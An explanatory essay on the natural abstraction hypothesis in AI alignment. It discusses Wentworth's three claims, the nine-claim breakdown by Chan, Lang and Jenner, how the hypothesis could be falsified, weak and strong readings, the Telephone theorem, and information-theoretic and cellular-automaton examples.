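# What would count against the natural abstraction hypothesis

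## What does the natural abstraction hypothesis say?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that the physical world lends itself to short summaries, that everyday human concepts such as "tree" or "water bottle" are summaries of this kind, and that minds of many different designs, including AI systems, end up with roughly the same concepts. John Wentworth set it out in April 2021 in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, where he announced a project to test it. Wentworth is an independent researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people want.

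In this literature, an *abstraction* is a summary of a system that discards most of its detail and keeps what is needed for some range of predictions. A *natural* abstraction is one that many different minds should arrive at because of the way the world is.

### The gear

Wentworth's standard illustration is a gear turning in a gearbox, from his earlier essay *Anatomy of a Gear*. Each atom's velocity has three components, so describing the motion of *n* atoms takes 3*n* numbers, and *n* is enormous even for a speck of metal. Neighbouring atoms jostle each other, so their motions correlate, but the correlation fades over a short distance. Measuring every atom in one small patch would therefore reveal almost nothing about the atoms in a patch on the far side.

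The exception is the patch's average motion, which gives a decent estimate of how fast the whole gear is turning. That speed affects the motion of every other patch and of the neighbouring gears. So the many quantities in one patch affect the many quantities elsewhere through a single number. An observer across the room who wants to predict where a particular tooth will be in a second needs only the gear's current angle and speed, not the motions of its individual atoms.

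Rotation speed is also available nearly everywhere in the gear. *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, a later post on the same example, uses measurements from patches of only a hundred or so atoms. Any one patch is enough for a reasonable estimate, so discarding a patch loses almost no information about the speed. Information is *redundant* if it can be recovered from many different parts of a system, which the velocity of one particular atom cannot.

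The gear example has limits. If you strike the gear and ask what note it makes, its small vibrations become relevant. A handful of numbers can't capture how cloth moves, and a fluid that has not mixed, such as oil lying on water, needs more than a list of overall concentrations. Wentworth argued in the essay that a short summary answers a broad range of questions, not all of them. An observer can also be too far away. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, point out that for an observer in another galaxy the gear's rotation is a low-level detail, lost in noise. "Far away" therefore has to mean far enough to lose information about the atoms but near enough to keep information about the rotation.

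### Three claims

Wentworth divided the hypothesis into three parts:

- *Abstractability*: for most physical systems, the information relevant far away fits in a summary much smaller than the system.
- *Human-compatibility*: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- *Convergence*: a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.

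He classed abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical questions. One detailed, realistic simulation could provide evidence on both. Researchers could compute what one region reveals about a distant one, count how many numbers it takes to summarize that information, and check whether those numbers correspond to anything people have words for. He regarded convergence as more mathematical. Ideally, theorems would establish which learning systems pick up which abstractions in which environments, and experiments on trained models would help work out what the theorems should be. But convergence is partly empirical too, because a theorem covers only the systems that satisfy its premises, and whether human brains or commercial neural networks satisfy them is a question of fact.

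Wentworth has not always presented the parts in the same order. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, he put convergence first, offered the match with human concepts as "an obvious next guess", and ended with the idea that natural abstractions mostly consist of information relevant at a distance. The change affects what would count against the hypothesis. Suppose many kinds of mind shared concepts that had nothing to do with information at a distance. Convergence would then fail on the 2021 wording, which says that minds converge on the far-away summaries. It would still hold on the 2022 wording, where only the account of what minds converge on would fail.

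Each of the three claims can be false while the other two are true, or as close to true as they can be without it. Evidence for one claim is therefore not necessarily evidence for all three.

Abstractability could be false even if human-compatibility and convergence were true. In a world where signals crossed most matter without loss, almost every distant event would depend on the exact state of almost every atom nearby. There might be a few exceptions, perhaps some gears and rocks, where noise still wiped out most of the detail. The inhabitants would have words for gears and rocks and little else, and every other mind in that world would have the same few concepts. Human-compatibility and convergence would hold for the summaries that existed, but abstractability would be false because it is a claim about *most* physical systems. (The claims aren't quite independent, since without the exceptions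 the other two would have nothing to refer to.) There is some reason to think the actual world is different. Wentworth argues in the slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that something like abstractability has to be true "pretty often" for science to work as it does. That seems right, though "pretty often" is weaker than "for most systems".

Human-compatibility could fail on its own in a world that abstracts just as ours seems to, where octopuses, machines and aliens all keep track of speed, mass and temperature but humans do not. Human words in that world classify objects by who made them and on which feast day, and none of them means speed. Convergence would still hold, because a wide variety of architectures need not include the human one.

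Convergence could fail even if the summaries exist and people use them, because other minds might work differently. One might have enough memory to track every atom without summarising. Another might predict the gearbox as well as any engineer but store everything in scrambled form. Wentworth himself raised this second possibility on AXRP, where he said that an optimal strategy could encrypt all its inputs and decrypt them on the way out, with apparent noise in between. He does not expect real systems to look like that, because he thinks selection (by evolution or by training) favours strategies that still work when the data change a little, and solutions that tolerate small changes in their own parameters. Convergence is a claim about what minds represent internally, so equally good predictions would not establish it, whether or not he is right about selection.

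### Nine claims

Chan, Lang and Jenner thought the three-way division was too coarse, and in March 2023 they replaced it with a background claim and two hypotheses of four parts each. The *Universality Hypothesis* (1a to 1d) is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The *Redundant Information Hypothesis* (2a to 2d) is a mathematical proposal about what those abstractions are. The three checked their understanding with Wentworth in person, and Jenner later wrote that Wentworth seemed to mostly agree with the breakdown, so a critic who uses it is not arguing against a version that opponents made up.

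| Claim | Content | Nearest of the three claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The universe allows good abstractions at all | Abstractability, in a loose sense |
| 1a | Most cognitive systems learn subsets of the same, relatively small body of information | Convergence |
| 1b | The abstractions they use form a roughly discrete set | None |
| 1c | General-purpose minds can learn all of these abstractions | Convergence |
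| 1d | Humans and machine-learning models both use them | Human-compatibility for humans, convergence for models |
| 2a | Natural abstractions are functions of redundant information | None; it specifies what "these summaries" are |
| 2b | Particular mathematical definitions capture this redundancy | None |
| 2c | Most information in the universe is not redundant | Abstractability |
| 2d | Locality, noise and chaos are the main reasons why | Abstractability, as its explanation |

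The finer division separates claims that the word "convergence" had grouped together. Under claim 1a, different minds may attend to a gear's angle, mass or temperature, but none will follow the thermal motion of one particular atom. This is compatible with an AI whose natural abstractions barely overlap with human ones. Claim 1c rules out a permanent gap of this kind. A person who has never seen snow has no concept of it but can learn the concept from a few examples. Under 1c, any general-purpose mind should be able to learn any natural abstraction in the same way, with the caveat that a larger mind may track things in more detail than human cognition can handle.

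Claim 1b, *discreteness*, has no counterpart among the three claims. Call the gear's rotation speed ω and its temperature *T*. One mind might track ω and *T* separately. Another might track only the mixture *a*ω + *bT*. Since *a* and *b* can vary smoothly, such mixtures form a continuum, each retaining slightly different information. Discreteness is the claim that minds use ω and *T*, with at most a little blur around each, rather than spreading out along this continuum. Without it, short summaries could be useful everywhere and still not be unique, and two minds could have nearly the same concept but not exactly the same one.

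Under claim 1d, humans use natural abstractions, but there may be natural abstractions that no human uses. Wentworth made a stronger claim in 2021, when he described the subsystems with small summaries as "exactly" the objects and categories people recognise. A natural abstraction that no language has a word for would contradict this stronger claim but not 1d.

On the mathematical side, 2a is also a one-way claim. The mixture *a*ω + *bT* is a function of redundant information, because ω and *T* are both redundant, but that does not make it natural. For 2b there are two candidate definitions of redundant information. In the first, one takes the variables that describe a system, picks one at random, redraws its value given all the others, and repeats this many times. Any information about the original values that remains in the final ones must have been redundant. The second uses the smallest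 variable that makes all the parts independent of one another once its value is known, which is close to what Wentworth later called a natural latent. He told Chan, Lang and Jenner that he was less confident of 2b than of most of the other claims. Claim 2c makes 2a informative, because if nearly everything were redundant, it would be no surprise that natural abstractions were too.

The explanation in 2d is that physical influence travels step by step, and other things interfere at most steps. After many steps, only the little that passed through each one almost intact remains. Wentworth's Telephone theorem is a formal result about such chains. But Chan, Lang and Jenner reviewed the theorems available in early 2023 and found none that implied any form of the Universality Hypothesis, showed discreteness, or showed that the redundant information is small. They advised readers to base their opinion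 of the main claims on other evidence.

### What a failed prediction refutes

Whether the hypothesis is true matters for AI alignment because people care about things like friends, music and trees, not the positions of particles. Specifying human values to a machine, or checking whether it has learned them, therefore requires concepts for such things. If the hypothesis is true, a capable AI system will have formed concepts close to the human ones, and researchers who look inside it have a good chance of finding them. In the best case, Chan, Lang and Jenner suggest, human values are themselves among the shared abstractions, and even quite simple alignment methods might work. If the hypothesis is false, an AI system's concepts might match human ones in every case anyone has tried but differ in other cases, and researchers would have to put more effort into making it use human concepts in the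 first place.

It is hard to say what evidence could show the natural abstraction hypothesis to be false, because the hypothesis predicts nothing by itself. A prediction follows from a hypothesis *H* together with *auxiliary assumptions*, which are extra premises about the instruments, the conditions and the case at hand. If *H* and the assumptions *A*₁ to *A*ₙ jointly imply an observation that does not occur, logic shows only that at least one of them is false, not which one. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine.

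Blaming an assumption for a failed prediction can be good science. When Uranus strayed from the orbit Newton's theory predicted, astronomers questioned the assumption that they knew all the planets, calculated where another one would have to be, and found Neptune there. When Mercury strayed, they looked for another planet again but never found one, and Newton's theory turned out to be wrong. In both cases, the new assumption had consequences that astronomers could check.

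A researcher might train a neural network to predict the motion of a gearbox, search its internals for a variable that tracks rotation speed, and find none. A defender of convergence could reply that the network may have been too weak, or of the wrong type, to count among the minds that the claim covers. The task may not have required the speed, or the variable may be there in a form that the search could not detect. The "distant" part of the gearbox may also have been too close, so that the small vibrations still mattered. Any of these could be true, but if the defender is free to choose among them after seeing the result, no result can count against the claim.

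When the search does find the variable, sceptics can discount the result just as freely. They can say that the researcher built the environment around a human concept, or that the search was flexible enough to find anything. These objections are also fair, and they are much stronger coming from someone who said beforehand what result would have convinced them.

A test therefore has to specify in advance which minds the claim covers, how far "far away" is, which predictions matter, and how close two internal variables must be to count as the same abstraction. The search method also needs to be tested on a system whose abstractions the experimenter already knows. Wentworth's plan included something close to this. He proposed to train models in simulated environments with known abstractions and then look for those abstractions. He was much less definite about which minds the hypothesis covers.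 When Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked him which agents it was about, Wentworth replied that the mathematics did not yet cover this. According to Chan, Lang and Jenner, his working answer a year later was "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures". That plausibly includes both brains and neural networks, but it does not specify how capable a system must be before its failure to learn an abstraction counts against convergence.

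## How do the weak and strong readings differ?

Versions of the hypothesis can't all be ranked from "weak" to "strong", though people who discuss it often use those labels, because the versions differ in more than one way. Callum McDougall's *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a long review of the evidence, opens with the claim that there exist abstractions which a wide variety of cognitive systems should converge on using. Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote in *Natural Abstractions* that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. McDougall's claim is weaker in that it would be true if there were only a few such abstractions, but stronger in that "converge" suggests the systems end up with the same ones. Chan, Lang and Jenner's claim requires only similarity, but it seems to be about abstractions in general.

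### Four dimensions

Readings of the hypothesis differ partly in how many abstractions they cover. A reading might cover a few physical quantities such as mass and temperature, most everyday human concepts, or all of them, including "debt" and "weekend".

Any version of the hypothesis also has to specify which minds it covers. A claim about humans alone would have some content, since people grow up with different languages and tools. A broader claim would include trained neural networks, and the broadest would include any capable agent that could be built. Every plausible version allows for some differences in what minds have observed. In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Alfred Harwood, a critic of the hypothesis, describes two systems with the same goals and freedom to explore, one with a colour camera and the other with an otherwise identical black-and-white camera. If only the system with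 the colour camera forms an abstraction for blue, Harwood thinks this would probably not count against the hypothesis, because the difference so obviously comes from the cameras.

McDougall adds a larger qualification, that AI systems should develop human-like abstractions only if they have similar *priors*, meaning what a mind assumes before it sees the data. Wentworth replied in a comment that this is technically true, but that the data should outweigh the prior for an extremely wide range of priors. The arithmetic supports him up to a point. Suppose one mind starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a true hypothesis and another with 1,000 to 1 against. If each observation doubles the odds in favour, then after thirty observations the second mind's odds are about a million to one in favour, and both minds are practically certain. But no number of observations can raise the probability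 of a hypothesis that a mind gave zero probability because it had no way to express it.

The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because McDougall's example is quantum mechanics, which people find unintuitive because they lack direct experience of it. That is more a shortage of data than a difference in priors. Still, if a sceptic finds an alien concept in an AI system, McDougall's position requires them to show that the system started from human-like priors, while under Wentworth's it is usually enough to show that the system had plenty of data.

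Likeness also comes in degrees. Two minds that track a gear's rotation speed might store it identically. If one uses radians per second and the other revolutions per minute, multiplying by about 9.55 converts the first to the second. Or one might store the speed in encrypted form, like the scrambled predictor that Wentworth described on AXRP, so that it has the same information but nobody without the key could translate it. Easy translation would be enough for alignment, but having the same information would not, because researchers have to be able to find the concept. *Natural Latents*, a 2025 paper on the mathematics, uses translation as its standard and examines when one of two agents who make the same predictions with different internal variables can guarantee a translation into the other's variables. Guaranteeing that a translation exists does not guarantee that it is short.

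Finally, a reading may or may not include discreteness. Combined with the three settings each for number, minds and likeness, this gives 54 possible readings, many of which can't be ranked by strength. "Every capable agent represents mass in exactly the same way" is very strong about minds and likeness but covers only one abstraction. "Every human concept is present, in some recoverable form, in language models trained on human text" covers thousands of abstractions but only one kind of mind. An alien engineer who managed without the concept of mass would refute the first claim but not the second.

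### Useful and unique abstractions

John Maxwell, who commented on Wentworth's 2021 announcement, proposed names for a stronger and a weaker version of the hypothesis, and McDougall adopted them. The stronger version, the *unique abstraction hypothesis*, is that there is one definitive natural abstraction, which humans and AI systems will converge on. The weaker version, the *useful abstraction hypothesis*, is that humans draw on a finite space of natural abstractions, small enough that a highly capable AI that searches widely has a good chance of finding ones that correspond to ours. Maxwell believes only the weaker version. He pointed out that people with nearly identical brains form different abstractions even within one academic field, and he took competing scientific schools as evidence against uniqueness.

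Wentworth has used a scatter plot to explain discreteness, and it also illustrates a middle ground between "unique" and "anything goes". Its points form six clusters in two rows of three. One clustering program might report six groups, another two (the top and bottom rows), and another three (left, middle and right). The plot therefore has a few answers rather than one, and Wentworth would not expect different programs' answers to spread along a continuum from two groups to six.

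The important part of Maxwell's definition is "small enough", because "finite" rules out almost nothing. Even ten yes-or-no features allow 2¹⁰²⁴ ways of sorting objects into two categories, a finite number with more than 300 digits. Suppose some part of the world has *N* equally good abstractions, people use one of them, and an AI system learns *K* of them at random. The chance that the system learns the human one is *K*/*N*. If *K* is 15 and *N* is 20, that is 75%, but if *N* is a million, it is practically zero. Neither Maxwell nor McDougall gave a figure for *N*. Even if the system does learn the human abstraction, someone still has to identify it among the fifteen.

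McDougall uses the distinction mainly to sort objections. Differences between cultures count against the unique hypothesis, but much less against the useful one. One case, from the alignment researcher Kaj Sotala, is traditional Polynesian navigation. A navigator sailing between two islands imagines a third island and tracks its position relative to the stars during the journey. Modern sailors think in terms of a chart seen from above, and each side has great difficulty understanding the other. If both methods count as natural abstractions, there is no unique one for navigating at sea. McDougall suggests that the useful hypothesis survives, because navigators throughout history may have been choosing from one discrete set of abstractions determined by the environment, with their choice depending on their tools, goals and knowledge.

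That reply requires a way to decide which methods belong in the set without relying on which ones navigators use. Otherwise every newly discovered method would be added to the set, and no method of navigation could count against the hypothesis.

McDougall also describes a way to keep the unique hypothesis: claim that some cultures' abstractions are not natural and arose from accidents of history. This is possible, but it somewhat weakens human-compatibility, since some everyday concepts would then not be natural. Anyone specifying a goal for an AI system would have to find out whether their own concepts were natural.

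A commenter on McDougall's post thought the two hypotheses could be reconciled. On this view, every system has one full summary, unique up to relabelling, that contains everything noise does not wipe out. Each mind learns part of it, depending on its senses and what it cares about. For a gear, the full summary might be its rotation speed ω and temperature *T*. A mind with a camera would learn ω, and a mind with only a heat sensor would learn *T*. This view also accounts well for Harwood's two cameras.

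But a full summary that is unique up to relabelling can still be divided into parts in different ways. In suitable units, the pair (ω + *T*, ω − *T*) contains the same information as (ω, *T*), so it is an equally good version of the full summary. One mind could learn ω while another learned ω + *T*. Both would have part of the same summary, but neither could calculate the other's variable from its own. Ruling this out requires discreteness, which does not follow from the uniqueness of the full summary. Without discreteness, the reconciliation rules out only minds that track details outside the full summary, such as the path of a single atom.

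### Claims that something exists

"There exist natural abstractions" is very hard to refute because it requires only that a wide variety of minds use at least one abstraction in common. If a researcher finds a neural network that has no concept of a tree, the claim could still be true, because "a wide variety" of minds leaves room for exceptions. Even if no network had that concept, some other abstraction could make the claim true. A refutation would have to show that no possible abstraction is widely shared.

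Harwood suspects that for any abstraction, one can build a system that fails to form it. If he is right, no abstraction is common to *all* minds. Some could still be common to most minds, or to all the minds that evolution and ordinary training produce. So a defender of the hypothesis can accept Harwood's point and give up only the most extreme reading.

The existential claim is also too easy to confirm. If people, bees and image classifiers all distinguished light from dark, that might be enough to make the claim true, but alignment researchers would have gained almost nothing.

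The weak reading can be refuted once someone puts a bound on each of its quantities. For example, a proponent could publish a list of 100 everyday concepts and specify a type of network, a minimum level of predictive skill, and a method of searching the networks for concepts. They could then claim that at least 80 of the concepts will turn up in at least nine out of ten such networks. Suppose a researcher trains 20 of these networks and finds a given concept in only 12. If the true rate were 90%, a result that poor would occur about once in 2,400 attempts, so the concept is very probably not one of the 80. The claim would be refuted if 21 concepts failed this way. The numbers are arbitrary, and a proponent who thought them too strict could choose others, as long as they did so before seeing the results.

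The table orders four readings by how much they rule out. The unique hypothesis implies the useful one, because a set with one member is a small set. In the other neighbouring rows, the stronger reading also roughly implies the weaker one.

| Reading | What it claims | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Existential | A wide variety of minds share at least one abstraction | Only a demonstration that no abstraction is widely shared |
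| Useful | Minds draw on a small set, so a capable AI probably has the human abstraction | Capable AI systems with the relevant data that usually lack it |
| Unique | Humans and AI systems converge on one definitive abstraction | Two capable minds with the same data and equally good abstractions that do not translate |
| Identical | Every capable agent has exactly the human concepts | One human concept missing from one capable agent |

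The existence of people who have never seen snow already refutes the claim in the bottom row, unless "capable agent" means one that has had all the same experiences. Hardly any experiment could count against the claim in the existential row. Most of the useful disagreement is about the two rows in between.

### Two ways to deny it

An *ontology* is the set of concepts in which a mind models the world. Applied to AI, the natural abstraction hypothesis is that nearly all powerful AI systems will have roughly the human ontology. The weak denial is that a fair number of them will not. The strong denial, a much bolder claim, is that almost none will.

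A few AI systems with alien concepts would support the plain denial but would do little for the stronger one. If the stronger denial is true, researchers should not keep finding that more and more powerful systems rely on human concepts. An AI system could know all about human concepts without thinking in them, just as an anthropologist can learn how a people classifies animals, and predict what they will call each one, while still using the categories of modern biology. A test of the stronger denial therefore has to examine which concepts the system uses for its own predictions and plans.

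Someone can consistently believe the stronger denial *because* they expect powerful AI systems to converge. Those systems might all model the world in similar ways that differ from ours. Evidence that AI models resemble one another would fit this view as well as it fits the natural abstraction hypothesis, so only a comparison with humans could distinguish the two views.

Both readings could be right about different systems. Chris Olah, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, drew a curve of how he expects a model's intelligibility to humans to change as the model gets stronger. On his curve, simple models such as linear regression are easy to understand. Stronger models are harder to understand because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and form "confused abstractions" instead. Intelligibility rises again as models' abstractions approach human level, then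 gradually falls once they pass it.

McDougall argues that any bump in this curve near human level would suggest some truth to the hypothesis. A curve that never tailed off in some cases would suggest a very strong form of it, which McDougall considers quite unlikely, especially for tasks where people have little prior knowledge. The commenter who proposed the reconciliation compared the final decline to the move from classical physics to quantum mechanics, with a very different set of concepts becoming the best available approximation. If the curve has a bump and then declines, *p* could be high for AI systems of roughly human ability and low for much stronger ones. However, the curve shows what Olah expected, not measurements.

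### Wentworth's credences

In a comment on McDougall's post, Wentworth said he had assigned about 70% to the natural abstraction hypothesis together with the claim that the *inputs* to human values, the things people care about, are natural abstractions. The post had reported this figure as his probability that a broad class of systems trained for predictive power would end up with a simple internal representation of human values. He added that he would now assign at least 85%, apparently to the same pair of claims. He was less certain whether human values are themselves a natural abstraction.

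The difference is between having a concept and knowing what people want done about it. Two neighbours who disagree about whether to cut down an oak still share the concept of a tree. Wentworth's figures apply to that shared concept, not to how much either neighbour wants to keep the oak.

Neither the weak nor the strong reading is an estimate of how likely AI is to turn out well. In the 2020 post *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth gave about a 10% chance that AI development on its current course would produce aligned systems without any special alignment technique.

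Two claims can't be more probable together than either is alone, so 85% for the pair means at least 85% for the natural abstraction hypothesis. It is unclear from the comment which reading Wentworth had in mind. An estimate of 85% would be cautious for the existential reading, which is true if even one abstraction is widely shared, but very confident for the unique reading.

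## What would show that the world does not abstract well?

Abstractability is a claim about how small summaries can be, so testing it means measuring something. Take a region *A* of some system and a distant region *B*. *Information at a distance* is what the state of *A* still tells you about the state of *B*, and its standard measure is the mutual information:

*I*(*A*;*B*) = Σ *p*(*a*,*b*) log₂ [ *p*(*a*,*b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*)) ]

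The sum runs over all pairs of states, and *p*(*a*,*b*) is the probability that *A* is in state *a* while *B* is in state *b*. The result, in bits, is zero if the regions are independent and one if learning the state of *A* reveals the outcome of a single fair coin toss in *B*.

Now replace *A* with a summary computed from it. The summary can't contain more information about *B* than *A* does, but it may contain nearly as much. With an error tolerance of 5%, we look for the smallest summary that keeps 95% of *I*(*A*;*B*). A region of a million variables abstracts well at that distance if this summary needs only five variables, but not if it needs 900,000.

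A single real number can encode a thousand others if you interleave their decimal digits, so if you simply count dimensions, every system has a one-dimensional summary. Counting bits instead, or allowing only smooth summaries, avoids this problem.

### A thousand noisy bits

Suppose *A* holds 1,001 independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and passes them along a chain. At every step, each of the first 1,000 bits flips with probability 0.1, while the last bit never flips.

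After *n* steps, a noisy bit's correlation with its original value is 0.8ⁿ, so it is wrong with probability *q* = (1 − 0.8ⁿ)/2. It still carries 1 + *q* log₂ *q* + (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*) bits of information about the original. The last two columns of the table show how many of the 1,001 bits a summary has to keep if it works by keeping some bits and dropping the rest. (A cleverer code could save some.)

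| Steps | Information in the 1,000 noisy bits | Information in the copied bit | Bits to keep for 90% of the total | Bits to keep for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 531 | 1 | 901 | 951 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 1 | 889 | 945 |
| 20 | 0.096 | 1 | 1 | 430 |
| 30 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After 10 steps, noise has destroyed more than 99% of the information in the noisy bits. But the rest is spread evenly over all of them, so a good summary is still almost as large as the system. After 30 steps, one bit is enough. At 20 steps, one bit captures 90% of the information but capturing 95% takes 430 bits, so the verdict depends on the tolerance. An advocate who measures at 30 steps and a sceptic who measures at 10 will both be correct, yet they will disagree about whether this chain abstracts well.

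One remedy is to report the whole curve instead of a single count. In a comment on Wentworth's 2021 announcement, John Maxwell suggested asking how much information at a distance each additional dimension adds. For a box of gas, he expected the first few numbers to capture most of it and details such as wind currents to add a little more. He also warned that the curve need not have an "elbow", a point where the gain from each dimension drops sharply. In the chain after 10 steps, the copied bit adds 11% of the total and each of the rest adds 0.09%, and a system with a curve like that has no natural place to stop summarising.

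### The Telephone theorem

Wentworth's main theorem about information at a distance comes from his 2021 post *The Telephone Theorem*, named after the game in which people whisper a message down a line. If *M*₀ is the original message and *M*ₙ is the version after *n* whispers, the information that *M*ₙ contains about *M*₀ can fall as *n* grows but never rise, because each player hears only the player before. It also can't fall below zero, so it must approach a limit. Later steps therefore lose almost no information, and they pass on almost perfectly whatever survives in the long run.

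The theorem also describes the form of the surviving information. Two successive versions contain exactly the same information about the original only if some function of one always equals some function of the next:

*f*ₙ(*M*ₙ) = *f*ₙ₊₁(*M*ₙ₊₁)

Wentworth calls this equality a *deterministic constraint*. In the game, it might be the length of the message. In a sealed box of gas, where the "whispers" are successive moments in time, the constraints are the energy, the number of molecules and the volume. Collisions between molecules amplify any uncertainty about the gas's other details until what we know about them is useless for prediction.

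The equality only has to hold in the limit, so imprecise copying is no objection to the theorem if there are enough copies. Wentworth's example is a piece of string. You cut two new pieces to match its length, throw the original away, cut two more to match each of those, and so on. Every cut adds an independent random error with standard deviation σ, so no piece matches its parent exactly. But the errors partly cancel in the average length of each generation. In the limit, that average is as accurate as one measurement of the original string with an error of standard deviation σ.

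None of this limits how large *f* is. If every bit in the chain of 1,001 bits copies perfectly, the theorem still holds, but the "summary" is the entire message. A commenter on the post gave what they called an uncharitable summary of the mathematics, which was that you need to keep only what *M*ₙ reveals about *M*₀, and you can't go on losing information forever. The theorem does rule out very little about the world, as this suggests, but the comment leaves out why Wentworth was excited about it. He explained in his September 2021 project update that looking for quantities that stay equal is much easier than computing probabilities over huge numbers of variables.

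Wentworth once wrote that abstractability was "now basically proven", though he noted that the dimension of the summary still needed work. Chan, Lang and Jenner objected in *Natural Abstractions* that the summary's low dimension was the claim itself. Wentworth agreed and said he had been a bit overexcited. He explained that intuitions from physics had led him to treat deterministic constraints as practically implying a small summary, which he said was arguably not true in general.

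Wentworth's generalised version of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, a companion result, doesn't fill the gap, because it assumes a small summary and derives what the probability distribution must then look like. A reply in the comments on *Information At A Distance Is Mediated By Deterministic Constraints*, another copy of the Telephone post, expresses the hope that some simple, common condition will limit the dimension. *The Plan* (2025), his most recent annual update, states the theorem more cautiously, saying that information that travels a nontrivial distance must be approximately conserved, but this still doesn't limit how much information travels that far.

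The infinite limit is also a problem. A bit that flips with probability one in a million at each step eventually loses all information about its starting value, so the theorem leaves it out. After 10,000 steps, though, the bit still retains 92% of that information. If people care about distances of thousands of steps rather than billions, the theorem leaves out most of what is relevant to them. In his reply to the critique, Wentworth accepted this point too and said the finite case had turned out harder than he expected.

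Many chains of regions lead away from any one region, each with its own constraints. Even if the summary needed for each chain is short, a summary for all of them could be long. Wentworth listed this as an open question in 2021. A test therefore has to specify whether the summary is meant for one distant region or all of them.

### The choice of variables

Chan, Lang and Jenner give a simple example in which the redundancy depends on how you describe the system. Two particles sit on a line, and all you know is that they are on the same side of zero. If one has a positive position, the other must too, so the two positions share information. But physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and in those coordinates the shared information can vanish.

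For example, suppose two particles are equally likely to be both near +3 or both near −3, and each position has a small, independent, normally distributed scatter of the same size. The two positions then share almost exactly one bit of information. If we describe the particles by their centre of mass and separation instead, the centre of mass contains that bit and the separation contains none of it. These two variables are completely independent, although together they describe the same two particles.

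Wentworth answered that physics supplies a preferred way to divide things up. Influence travels between neighbouring patches of space and time, so variables that mix the states of distant patches are artificial, and an evolving agent's senses don't mix them either. Changing how you describe the inside of each patch doesn't change the information it shares with the others. Jenner was not fully convinced. He thought it perfectly reasonable to describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass and each one's displacement from it, and added that many small local changes of variable can add up to a large one.

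For abstractability, Wentworth's answer seems mostly good enough. The claim is about what is relevant *far away*, so it already assumes that the world is divided into patches, and the centre of mass of two distant particles isn't in either particle's patch. An experimenter can fix the patches in advance and rule out coordinates that span more than one. But this leaves open how finely to describe each patch, and the result in some of the hardest cases depends on that choice.

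### Systems that carry detail a long way

English text carries about one bit of information per character once you allow for its predictability, so a novel of 500,000 characters contains very roughly 500,000 bits. If libraries in Oslo and Lima own the same edition, someone reading the Oslo copy can predict every letter of the Lima copy. Almost none of the information is lost over the 11,000 kilometres between them, and a handful of numbers can't replace it.

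Whether the novel refutes abstractability depends on what you compare its information with and which probabilities you use. Half a million bits is a tiny summary compared with the number of atoms in the paper, so the claim holds easily by that measure, but it is no summary at all compared with the number of letters. If you already have the text of a billion books and don't know which one is on the shelf in Lima, 30 bits are enough to identify it. The mutual information is then at most 30 bits, because the rest of the novel is already part of your background knowledge.

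DNA raises the same problem on a larger scale. The human genome has about three billion letters, or six billion bits uncompressed at two bits each, and most of it is the same in people on different continents. In the comments on his announcement, Wentworth wrote that if a single tree were all that remained of the Earth, much of its genetic sequence would predict nothing far away. But because there are many genetically similar trees, he thought the typical sequence could well be a natural abstraction. He accepted that it is too large for a human brain to store, but pointed out that people can still refer to it and learn about it.

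This position is consistent, but it makes the claim weaker than the examples of gears and gases suggest. A summary can be "much smaller than the system" and still contain billions of bits. DNA is therefore a counterexample to the stronger prediction that a few numbers will suffice.

Glass is a problem for a different reason. The atoms of a crystal repeat a small pattern, so a few numbers describe where nearly all of them sit. The atoms of a glass are disordered, and their arrangement barely changes from one year to the next. To predict next year's arrangement, you need to know the current one atom by atom, and a cubic micrometre contains tens of billions of atoms. Glass therefore abstracts very badly if distance in time counts. It abstracts well across space, because you can learn almost nothing about the atoms in one corner of a window from those in the opposite corner, and someone across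 the room needs only the window's shape, colour and transparency. In his announcement, Wentworth allows "far away" to have various senses, and he applies the Telephone theorem to time as well as space. A defender could reasonably insist on distance in space, but would have to specify this in advance rather than in response to the example of glass.

A system can be complicated without being a counterexample. A commenter on *The Plan* (2025) brought up the freezing point of methanol, which is −98°C. A computer simulation can reproduce that number, but nobody can explain intuitively why it isn't −96°C, because it depends on many interactions between molecules. This summary is hard to calculate, but it is a single number that anyone with a thermometer can use without knowing where it came from.

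Maxwell thought the social sciences were a notable exception to the rule that a few variables are enough for prediction. He may be right, but poor predictions don't prove it. Predictions could be poor because the relevant summary is large, because researchers have not found a small one, or because little information survives. In the last case the system would still abstract well, since a small summary would hold all the information that survives.

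### Cellular automata and compressed parameters

Artificial worlds let us check such things exactly. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules. Under rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its neighbours is black, and otherwise turns white.

If rule 90 starts with a pattern 1,000 cells wide on a white background, then after 1,024 steps the row contains two copies of the pattern, one shifted 1,024 cells to the left and the other the same distance to the right. (After any power of two, 2ᵏ, a cell is black if exactly one of the two cells 2ᵏ places away was black at the start.) Predicting either copy requires knowing the entire pattern, so the rule 90 world does not abstract at this distance.

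A little noise changes this. If each cell has a one in 10,000 chance of flipping by accident at each step, then by step 1,024 each cell in a copy depends on 59,049 separate chances of an accident, and it matches the original with a probability of about 50.0004%. This gives some support to the view that noise is a large part of why the real world abstracts. It also suggests looking for exceptions in systems that suppress noise, such as cells that proofread DNA and computers that correct errors.

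Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld (2004), in *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems*, looked for simpler large-scale descriptions of these automata. They grouped the cells into blocks of two, three or four and replaced each block with a single coarse cell. They then searched for a new rule that would update the coarse cells correctly without the detail inside the blocks. They found such a rule for 240 of the 256 automata, including rule 110. Rule 110 can carry out any computation a computer can, so there is no general shortcut for predicting its exact long-term behaviour.

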